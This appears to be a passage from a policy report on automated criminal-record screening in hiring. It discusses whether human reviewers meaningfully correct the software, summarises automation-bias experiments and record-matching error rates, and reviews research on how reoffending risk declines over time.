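A win for the plaintiffs would improve notice to applicants more than it would change who gets hired. Applicants would see their scores and could correct errors such as a wrong job title or a stranger's profile. But the score itself would be as hard to dispute as any other prediction, and employers could still reject everyone who scored a two.

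### What each side would have to concede

A screening firm could not rely on a client's right to make the final decision if the client never used it. To rely on human review, the firm should be able to show that clients read the files and sometimes depart from its recommendation. It would also have to answer for its own matching and classification, even when the client wrote the rule applied to the results.

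People who want to treat scores and flags as decisions would have to accept that many are not. A flag that prompts a manager to read the file and talk to the applicant is working as intended, and a law that treated it as a refusal would discourage firms from sending doubtful cases to people. Supporters of this view would also have to accept part of the reasoning in CoreLogic. A landlord who excludes anyone with a shoplifting charge has chosen that policy, and suing the company that ran the search would not stop the landlord from getting the same result from another supplier.

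The ICO would have to give up either its exclusion for preset rules or its reason for disregarding designers. Giving up the reason would do far more harm, because every automated system has a designer, and employers could claim that person as the human involved. Without the exclusion, the care home could still use its ten-year table, but it would have to explain each refusal and offer a review. It could avoid both duties by having the manager consider an applicant's file before refusing them.

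## Do human reviewers correct the software?

Suppose the care-home manager sees a red label beside the applicant's name and clicks "reject" without opening the certificate. European and UK law treat the refusal as a human decision only if the manager's involvement was meaningful. Employers, screening firms and legislators rely on reviewers like this manager to notice when a conviction belongs to someone else, a charge is misclassified or an old theft no longer matters. Studies suggest that reviewers often follow the software instead, and that they do better when they have their own information and time to use it.

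### The test of a meaningful review

The ICO's draft guidance sets out criteria for every decision about a person. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

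The review has to come before the employer applies the decision. If a manager sends the rejection on Monday and reads the file on Wednesday, the review is an appeal, and the job may already be filled.

Some reviewers lack either the information or the authority to correct the software. A manager with full power to hire may see only a label, as the leasing agent did in the CoreLogic case. An administrator may read the whole file but have orders to refuse anyone the software marks "not eligible". Neither review would meet the ICO's criteria.

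The ICO does not count occasional spot checks as human involvement, because software alone still decides the cases that nobody checks. If a manager checks one rejection in 20, the other 19 are solely automated. An employer can learn from spot checks how often its software goes wrong, but they don't help applicants whose files nobody reviews.

How far a decision relied on profiling matters in law because, as the ICO explains, profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. A manager can check a conviction against a certificate in a minute, but cannot check a "reliability" score of 41 without knowing what went into it.

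Employers should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. The draft sets no minimum time for a review and no rate at which reviewers should disagree with the software, so an employer may find it easier to document a review than to show that it works.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes the Austrian case about software that grouped jobseekers. After the case went back to a lower court, that court treated several controls as evidence that the decisions were not solely automated. The employment service trained its advisers to make independent assessments, had them routinely scrutinise results and discuss them with jobseekers, and kept records. Jobseekers could also get an independent review. Discussing the result is probably the most useful of these controls, because the jobseeker may tell the adviser something missing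 from the software's data. An organisation could have all the others and its advisers could still agree with the software every time.

### What employers were doing

Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study believed that people made their decisions, but the evidence often showed otherwise. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's March 2026 report on the study, describes what their managers did.

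Employers generally told hiring managers to review candidates' scores on a dashboard and manually choose who advanced. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. They focused on people near the top of the list and either approved the software's assessment of everyone else or did not intervene at all.

The ICO's case study describes a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager read the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and could have read the answers first.

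A candidate rated green in the same competition gets a human decision. Two people applying for the same job can therefore get different amounts of human involvement, and the one the software rates badly gets less. The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person meaningfully considers each candidate, or accept that software is deciding and provide the four legal safeguards.

In a contrasting example, which the ICO accepts as meaningful human involvement, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and interview answers, and can also consult CVs before deciding. Both employers might say that "a manager makes the final decision", so a regulator would have to look at what the managers open and read.

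Employers took part in the ICO's research voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Those with something to hide had little reason to volunteer, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The ICO studied processes, not outcomes, as its *Key findings* chapter explains, so its research doesn't show how many candidates rated red a careful manager would have put through.

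Some survey results are more reassuring. The ICO's impact assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. But the employers in the ICO's own study would presumably have given similar answers. In a survey by the background-checking platform Zinc, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

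The ICO was studying tools that sift applications, where a manager with hundreds of candidates has a reason to start at the top of the list. Background checks usually come later and cover fewer people. A manager who has already chosen our applicant has some incentive to read the certificate properly, because rejecting them means starting again. That incentive disappears if the employer checks several finalists at once and can take one with a blank certificate.

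### How readily people follow a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, such as when a manager rejects an applicant over a conviction that belongs to someone else. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a manager hires a dangerous applicant because the software found nothing.

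Reviewers may agree with the software because it is right, so agreement alone does not show automation bias. To test for it, researchers need cases in which they know the advice is wrong or unfair.

#### Hiring with a biased assistant

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online in the United States and asked them to choose whom to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included partly to disguise the purpose of the experiment.

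Participants first chose without any advice. They then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real language models. Because participants had to pick three people, they could not treat both groups equally, and the researchers estimated how likely they were to choose more white candidates than others. These are the results for high-status jobs:

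| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and reduced severe bias only slightly. Some who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant still followed them in some conditions. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference.

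The experiment may overstate how badly reviewers would do with a false match. The four main candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the AI to break a tie was not ignoring evidence that it was wrong. When software matches a stranger's conviction to an applicant, however, the middle name or date of birth may reveal the mistake. The finding on bias is still serious, because a manager who sees a few files at a time has little chance of noticing that the software flags one group more often, and each recommendation may look reasonable on its own.

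Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that this reduced bias by 13%. In the paper itself, the order of the tasks had an overall effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Employers therefore have little reason to expect much from a five-minute test.

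#### Professionals who distrusted good advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

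The applicants were real people who had already done a task. The job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and the loan applicants had decided how much of a sum of money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had performed well. One group of professionals decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

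The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. These professionals were still just as likely to follow its advice as others were to follow the fair AI. Participants slightly favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

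Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a system even when it performs well.

An employer's reviewers could therefore lose much of the software's accuracy while still letting some of its bias through. One reason may be that the professionals knew only the few characteristics of each applicant that the AI had already used. They could not telephone anyone or read a reference to find facts that might correct it.

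#### Advice that confirms a suspicion

A reviewer may also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to trust the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But in the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

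This selective pattern did not appear in their third experiment, which used civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with help from a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, though the experiment could not show how long the effect would last.

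Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively in *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might overrule a bad recommendation that surprised them. In vetting, though, a manager who already distrusts people with convictions will find a red label convincing and is unlikely to look for a reason to doubt it.

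#### Findings from 2026

Newer experiments suggest that automation bias depends a good deal on who the reviewers are and how much effort it takes to disagree. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets at West Point followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for members of the public. The cadets were about as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. Training may explain the cadets' lower rate of following incorrect advice, but they differ from the public in many other ways. The experiment also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they would notice something the system had missed.

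The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. Screening software gives managers a similar incentive to agree with it if accepting "not eligible" takes one click but overriding it takes a written justification and a call to head office.

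*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, is more encouraging. It compared recruiters searching a CV database by hand, AI matching and a combination of the two. Recruiters' lists were fairer between men and women than the AI's, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. The study measured gender balance, not whether the recruiters picked the right people.

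### When reviewers did correct the score

The best field evidence that people can catch faulty software comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The evidence is now quite old, and the tool was a statistical model much simpler than today's AI. But the decisions were real, and a technical fault created a test that researchers could not ethically have arranged.

Staff at the hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

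De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen for 11,802 reports. Staff treated reports with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was right, so they were not following the screen blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others.

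Later visits suggest that this was good judgement. In this band, the county offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated reports that the tool had scored too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff decisions also moved closer to the tool's corrected scores after the county introduced it, so staff had not simply ignored it.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. The 57% figure is the more relevant one for our applicant, because a false match or a misclassified charge also makes a person look riskier than they are. The comparison is imperfect, since staff may have had good reasons to investigate some mislabelled reports, and many of the errors in the scores were small.

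De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Staff heard the allegations themselves, and they had the access and time to look up the original records, which were often correct even when the tool had misread them. They had learned the job before they had the tool, so they knew how to judge a report without a score. The researchers could not test these conditions separately. Access to the original information is evidently not enough, because the manager in the ICO's case study could read every candidate's answers but only glanced at the red ones.

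Reviewers are finding it harder to gain experience judging cases without a score. A personnel officer who started work this year may never have assessed a criminal record without software that suggests an answer. Employers could have new staff review old files unaided before giving them access to the software.

### Does requiring a reviewer make bad software acceptable?

Drawing on a survey of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argues that oversight rules can legitimise bad tools. The policies assume that people can do the oversight expected of them, but he thinks the evidence gives little reason to believe this. He says the policies therefore give governments a "false sense of security" about adopting a faulty algorithm.

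Oversight rules also change who gets the blame. Suppose a council buys tenant-screening software that often confuses people with similar names. Having an officer review each match makes the purchase look safer, but the software still makes the same errors. The vendor can say that staff are supposed to verify each match, and the council can say that a trained officer approved each refusal. If an applicant loses a flat because of a false match, both can blame the officer, who had two minutes to check it and no access to the court file.

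Green proposes that public bodies justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would have to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and submit the justification to public, democratic review. This would move the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution.

In reply to Green, supporters of human review can cite the Allegheny study, which shows that people sometimes correct a faulty tool. If the county had fully automated the hotline, nobody would have caught the badly wrong scores. Supporters can also argue that most of the failures came from conditions employers can change, such as haste, missing information and one-click agreement.

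This reply answers the claim that oversight cannot work, but not the claim that governments should stop assuming it does. Green's demand for evidence would help his critics, because an employer that had created good conditions for review could prove it. It would be reasonable to require this evidence from a police force or a large employer. A care home with one manager cannot run an experiment, so the vendor should supply evidence of how people perform when they use its product, not just how the software performs alone.

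Using a second AI as the reviewer does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines language models that use another program's findings to audit software for security flaws, and its title refers to their "asymmetric deference" to that evidence. A second model with access to different records might still be a better reviewer than a hurried manager, but an employer would need to test it in the same way.

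### Conditions for a review that works

Experiments support some of the usual proposals for improving human review, but others are sensible management practices that nobody seems to have tested on background checks.

#### Judging the file before seeing the label

*Trusting the Tool* notes in its review of earlier research that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. One of the main experiments, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, used a task about choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance on the AI, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An employer that asks its managers which version of the software they prefer may therefore choose a less effective one.

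The care-home manager, for example, would write a provisional view such as "one old theft, ask about it" before seeing whether the software's result is "not eligible". *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) similarly recommends that AI-assisted social science include human approval at points before the results are visible. It did not measure what the reviewers paid attention to, so it supports this design only indirectly.

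If managers record their own view before seeing the software's, the employer can also measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a measure that counts the cases in which someone abandons a correct first answer because the system gave a wrong one. Without a record of the first answer, an employer cannot tell whether the software changed a manager's mind or the manager already agreed with it.

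Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A useful explanation in vetting would therefore be one that a manager can check at once, such as "matched on surname and year of birth; middle name differs". A paragraph on why the applicant seems unreliable might only make the score more persuasive. The title of a parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), suggests that explanations may help with bias in particular.

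#### Minutes per case

The time available for each file is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each one works, divided by the number of files. One person who reviews files for seven hours a day has 2,100 minutes in a five-day week.

| Files in the week | Minutes for each |
|---|---|
| 30 | 70 |
| 100 | 21 |
| 500 | 4.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 |

If a proper review takes 20 minutes (five to read the certificate and application, ten to speak to the applicant, and five to write down reasons), one reviewer can handle 105 files in a 35-hour week. An employer with 500 files a week needs almost five reviewers. If it has only one, that reviewer will drop the phone call first, even though the call may be the only way to learn that a conviction on the certificate belongs to somebody else.

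Letting software clear blank certificates can give reviewers more time for the rest. If an employer checks 1,000 people in a week and 100 certificates show something, one reviewer would have about two minutes per file to review all 1,000, but 21 minutes per file to review only the 100. This helps applicants only if the employer uses the extra time for the remaining files rather than cutting the reviewer's hours.

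The evidence that more time reduces automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes research on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task, but the finding that recruiters' lists became fairer with more deliberation supports allowing more time. Extra time is useful mainly for finding out something new, because a manager learns nothing more by looking at the same score for 20 minutes instead of two. The time also has to come before the decision and include a chance to reply, which the TaskUs plaintiff says he never got.

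#### Override rates

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring cases where reviewers overrule the software, partly to detect the reviewers' own bias, but their experiment did not test such monitoring. The professionals they interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly proposes giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

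An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If managers overturn five of 500 flags, they may be careless or the software may be very good. A high rate is not a better target, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected a lot of advice that would have earned them money.

Comparing reviewers is more informative. If an employer assigns files at random and one manager clears 40% of flagged applicants while another clears 2%, the difference must come mostly from the managers. The employer can read a sample of both managers' files to find out which is making mistakes. It should also compare override rates between groups of applicants, because a manager may be more lenient with some groups than others.

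#### Planted mistakes

An employer can test reviewers by adding invented files with known errors to their queue. One file might contain a conviction record with a date of birth that does not match the applicant's, and another a shoplifting charge that the software has labelled as robbery. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

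If real mistakes are rare, reviewers may be more likely to miss them, which is another reason to plant some. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Checking a criminal record is a different task, but a manager who has seen 200 correct matches in a row may also stop expecting a wrong one.

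No study of background checks seems to have tested whether planting files with deliberate errors makes reviewers more careful. An employer that planted enough of them could at least measure how well reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 79%.

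A single care home could never plant that many files, but a screening firm could plant them across all its clients and tell each client how often managers who use the firm's product notice that a conviction belongs to someone else.

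## How accurate are criminal-record checks and predictions of reoffending?

Some criminal records are incomplete or matched to the wrong person, and old convictions don't reliably predict misconduct at work. Without these problems, a human reviewer would add little to software. The size of the errors affects all five legal positions. The UK's right of challenge is more useful to applicants if mistakes are common and applicants can see them. An automatic statutory bar is tolerable only if false matches are extremely rare. A rule that lets software clear people but not refuse them relies on the search finding every relevant record.

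### How records go wrong

Private screening firms in the United States mostly link records by name, alias and date of birth, whereas the police use fingerprints. *Study shows background checks don't always check out* (Ours, 2024) reports an example from the criminologist Robert Stewart. A man with two old drug convictions had once used an alias similar to one used by a stranger with a very long record. For decades, background checks attributed the stranger's charges, including attempted murder, to the man.

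A record can also belong to the right person but lack the outcome of the case, so a dismissed charge looks as if it is still open. Official files have this fault too. In *Technical Advances in Background Checking and the Impact on Work Opportunities*, Sarah Lageson, a criminologist at Rutgers University, reports on the state records she obtained for 98 New Jersey residents. Fifteen of them had at least one charge with no available outcome, and 13 had an arrest marked as awaiting court, often from more than ten years earlier. A man she calls Rakim lost his job after 18 years as a primary school guard when a new check revealed a minor theft conviction from 1991. He could not apply to have the conviction expunged because his file listed six other charges without outcomes, and the court no longer had any record of them.

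Firms that collect the same case from several places may list it more than once. In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, a woman alleges that a report by the screening company HR-Revolution repeated two of her cases, split a merged case in two and left out dismissals. She says her new employer, a health and rehabilitation facility, sent her away in front of her orientation class on the day the report arrived (Romero, 2026, *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting*). The court has not tested her claims. Software that counts entries would treat someone with such a report as a repeat offender.

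Expunged records reappear because a court order does not reach every copy. Lageson describes an IT worker whose case a judge had dismissed and expunged. Two months later he found his name in a police list of arrests and his photograph on a county website. Dozens of other sites had copied the photograph from there.

### Private reports compared with official files

Lageson and Stewart measured these errors in *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024). For 101 people in New Jersey, each with at least one past charge, they compared fingerprint-based state records with reports from a screening firm covered by the FCRA and an unregulated "people search" website. The charge counts below are from Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives and Costing Billions* or are calculated from them.

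| | Regulated report | People-search site |
|---|---|---|
| Official charges missed, out of 1,323 | 672 (51%) | 1,065 (80%) |
| Charges listed that the state record lacked | 472 | 715 |
| Those charges as a share of all charges listed | 42% | 73% |
| People with at least one wrongly listed charge | 60% | 50% |
| People with at least one missing charge | 90% | 92% |

The regulated reports were better than the website but still missed half the charges. An employer that relied on them would have rejected some people for offences they had not committed and been unaware of offences that others had committed.

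These figures probably don't represent American background checks in general. Legal aid organisations referred the participants, many of whom wanted help with their records, so the sample may contain unusually messy files. One man's report had 78 charges that were not on his state record, about a sixth of all the extra charges on the regulated reports. Some charges missing from the reports may have been lawfully omitted, because the FCRA generally stops firms from reporting arrests more than seven years old that did not lead to conviction. The comparison used New Jersey's files, so a genuine charge from another state could also look like an error. But even if half of the affected participants were excluded for such reasons, 30% would still have a wrong charge on a regulated report.

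### TransUnion and the terrorist list

The best-known American case on name matching is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three big credit agencies, sold businesses a service that checked customers against a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names.

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in February 2011. His credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on the list, and the salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead. The alert was literally true, since the names matched, but the salesman took a possible match to mean that Ramirez himself was on the list.

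Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters about the list. Within a seven-month period, TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them that included the alert. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm and could sue in federal court over the inaccuracy. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files. A firm therefore doesn't face damages in federal court for false matches until it sends them to someone.

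The CFPB withdrew two advisory opinions on preventing such errors, along with 65 other documents, effective 12 May 2025. One opinion, from 2021, had warned firms against matching by name alone. The other, from 2024, had required procedures to keep duplicated and expunged entries out of reports, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) left open the possibility of reinstating some of the documents after a review, and did not identify anything wrong with the advice on accuracy.

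The FCRA's accuracy duty is unchanged, and the HR-Revolution lawsuit relies on it. But a regulator's published view that matching by name alone breaks the law is no longer in effect, so an applicant has to persuade a judge that the practice is illegal.

### How many flagged people have no record?

Suppose a screening firm checks 100,000 applicants, and 10% of them have a conviction that the employer may see. The software finds 75% of those people, which is close to Lageson and Stewart's result, where private sources found charges for 77 of 101 participants. Suppose it also attaches a stranger's conviction to 2% of the applicants who have none. The 2% is an assumption, because Lageson and Stewart's study included nobody with a clean record and no other research seems to have measured the rate.

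The software then correctly flags 7,500 people and wrongly flags 1,800 of the 90,000 with no conviction. About 19% of the 9,300 flagged applicants have done nothing. In general, if *p* is the share of applicants with a record, *d* the share of those records that the software finds and *f* the false-match rate, then:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*]

The result depends heavily on what share of applicants have records. If only 2% do, the same software produces 1,500 correct flags and 1,960 false ones, so 57% of the people flagged have no record. Care work may attract few applicants with records, because people with convictions know that the home will check and may not apply.

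Better identifiers reduce false matches much more than any plausible improvement in the reviewer. The rates in this table are also assumptions, again with 10,000 people who have a record:

| What the firm matches | Records found | False-match rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and approximate age | 75% | 2% | 7,500 | 1,800 | 19% |
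| Name and full date of birth | 70% | 0.1% | 7,000 | 90 | 1.3% |
| Fingerprints | 95% | 0.001% | 9,500 | 1 | 0.01% |

Requiring the exact day and month of birth to match could in theory cut false matches among people born in the same year by a factor of about 365. The table uses a factor of only 20, because clerks mistype dates and firms loosen their rules to allow for these errors. A strict rule also misses some genuine records with mistyped dates, which raises the number of people the firm misses from 2,500 to 3,000.

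Matching people to records by full date of birth is less reliable when their names are common. If a database holds 1,000 convicted men called John Smith, born over a span of 50 years, a John Smith with no convictions has about a 5% chance of sharing a full date of birth with at least one of them. One of Lageson and Stewart's participants lost a job because of another man's conviction for assaulting a police officer. The two men had the same name and birthday, and three of the last four digits of their social security numbers matched. Accurso notes that the CFPB had warned that false matches are more likely among Hispanic, Black and Asian people because they share fewer surnames. An employer with a low overall error rate could therefore still wrongly flag many applicants from one community.

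Fingerprint searches nearly eliminate the problem of matching records to the right person, but those records may still lack case outcomes. Shawn Bushway told the EEOC in 2008 (*Statement of Shawn D. Bushway*) that fingerprint searches had well-known problems with outcomes, but that private searches by name and date of birth were substantially worse and might miss up to half the people with records. Fingerprint searches also miss offences for which the police never took prints, which is common for minor offences.

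Fingerprinting every applicant would be expensive and intrusive. A firm could instead compare a second identifier, such as a middle name or past address, whenever its software finds a match, and ask for fingerprints only if doubt remains. The DBS already offers fingerprinting in doubtful cases. With both steps, reviewers would have far fewer false matches to catch and more time for records that do belong to the applicant.

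### How the risk falls with time

Once an employer knows that a conviction is genuine, it has to judge how likely the person is to reoffend. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) asked how long a person must go without another arrest before their risk of being arrested again is no higher than that of other people the same age.

They used records of more than 88,000 people first arrested as adults in New York State in 1980, with 27 years of later history. For each year they took the people who had not yet had another arrest and calculated the share who got one that year. Statisticians call this the hazard rate, and it is close to what an employer wants to know about someone with a nine-year-old record. Blumstein and Nakamura then found the point at which the rate fell to that of the general population:

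| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

The general population is a lenient comparison because it includes recently arrested people. When the arrest risk of people with criminal records had fallen to the general population's level, roughly one in ten could still expect an arrest within a year.

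An employer choosing between applicants is more likely to compare a person with a record to one who has never been arrested. The risk for people with a record came close to that of never-arrested people but was still slightly higher even after 20 years. If the employer would accept an annual risk up to five percentage points higher, an 18-year-old arrested for a property crime met that standard after 4.8 years and one arrested for violence after eight. That margin is generous, because fewer than 3% of never-arrested people are arrested in a given year even at 16. An employer using it could accept applicants with more than double the risk of never-arrested people.

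The study also did not cover arrests outside New York, and including them would lengthen these periods. It counted arrests that never led to a conviction, and Blumstein and Nakamura expected that a study of only convicted people would find longer periods too.

Later work by RAND, an American research organisation, used convictions. In *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction*, Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) studied more than a million people in North Carolina and proposed a "reset principle", under which a model must estimate a person's risk on the day of the background check, not on the day of sentencing or release. Tools built for courts and prisons would overstate the risk of our care-home applicant because they ignore the nine years since. After long enough without a conviction, even people with extensive records came to resemble those who had started with the lowest risk. The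 group's risk falls partly because people change and partly through selection, as those most likely to reoffend soon do so and drop out of the group.

RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026) gives annual reconviction rates for people first convicted at 22 of a misdemeanour, a less serious offence. The rate is 3% one year after the conviction, 2% after five years and 1.6% after nine. The corresponding rate for 20-year-olds with no convictions is about 2%.

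### What this implies for fixed look-back periods

These findings support some limit on how far back an employer looks. They don't identify one correct number of years, because the risk of reoffending declines gradually and depends on the person's age and number of convictions. Current limits range from the usual four years for a Dutch certificate of conduct to seven for most screening reports in California and 11 for many English convictions. Blumstein and Nakamura knew of no empirical basis for the seven-year period that the US government applied to port workers.

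The care home's ten-year rule would be hard to defend with the RAND figures. Suppose the home had extended its exclusion period from five years to ten. Of every 1,000 extra people it refused, about 16 to 20 would have been convicted of any offence in the following year. If it replaced them with 1,000 20-year-olds who had no record, it could expect about 20 of those to be convicted. *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* objects that fixed cutoffs can lead an employer to reject an older person with a conviction and hire a younger one who is more likely to be arrested.

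The comparison favours the rule if the home would instead hire a 45-year-old with no convictions, who is probably a lower risk. But by the same reasoning, the home should be equally wary of hiring anyone aged 20, and few care homes could staff their shifts if they were.

Research also casts doubt on tables that list disqualifying offences. RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024) reports that time since the last conviction, age and the number of convictions predict reoffending much better than the type of crime, because most offenders do not specialise. One estimate put specialisation at 0.17 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This finding is in tension with American fair-chance law, since courts and states tell employers to consider the nature of the offence and its relation to the job.

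The type of offence may still matter because some offences would do more harm if repeated. An applicant once convicted of shoplifting and another once convicted of assaulting a patient could each have a 2% chance of another conviction. A care home has good reason to treat them differently, although it should not assume that someone who once stole is especially likely to steal again.

### Statistical tools and human judgement

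Employers can estimate risk in several ways. A statistical tool combines facts using a fixed formula. In structured professional judgement, a trained person rates a set list of risk factors and reaches an overall view, much as DBS caseworkers do in some barring cases. In unaided judgement, someone reads the file and judges the risk.

R. Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon compared all three methods in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (2009), which combined results from 118 samples. They measured how far apart the ratings of reoffenders and non-reoffenders were, in standard deviations. The last column converts this gap into the chance that the method would rate a random reoffender as riskier than a random non-reoffender, where 50% is no better than guessing. The conversion makes the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

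| Method | Difference in ratings | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tools designed for sexual reoffending | 0.67 | 68% |
| Structured professional judgement | 0.46 | 63% |
| Unaided professional judgement | 0.42 | 62% |

The statistical tools were the most accurate, but they would still rank nearly a third of pairs wrongly. Adding structure to professional judgement improved accuracy only slightly here, although few of the samples tested this. A more recent review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2025), *Are Risk Assessment Tools More Accurate Than Unstructured Judgments in Predicting Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending?*, combined studies that compared the methods directly and also found that tools were more accurate than unstructured judgement.

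Simple tools can predict reoffending as well as complicated ones. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people online to predict whether Florida defendants would reoffend within two years. Individuals were right about 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial tool used by courts, was right about 65% of the time. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time.

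Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they were right, which no hiring manager can expect. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without this feedback in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). Without feedback, people predicted violent reoffending correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS. But only about 11% of the defendants reoffended violently, so predicting that none of them would do so would also have been right 89% of the time. People did badly largely because they predicted violence far too often. A manager who rarely sees a criminal record may make the same mistake.

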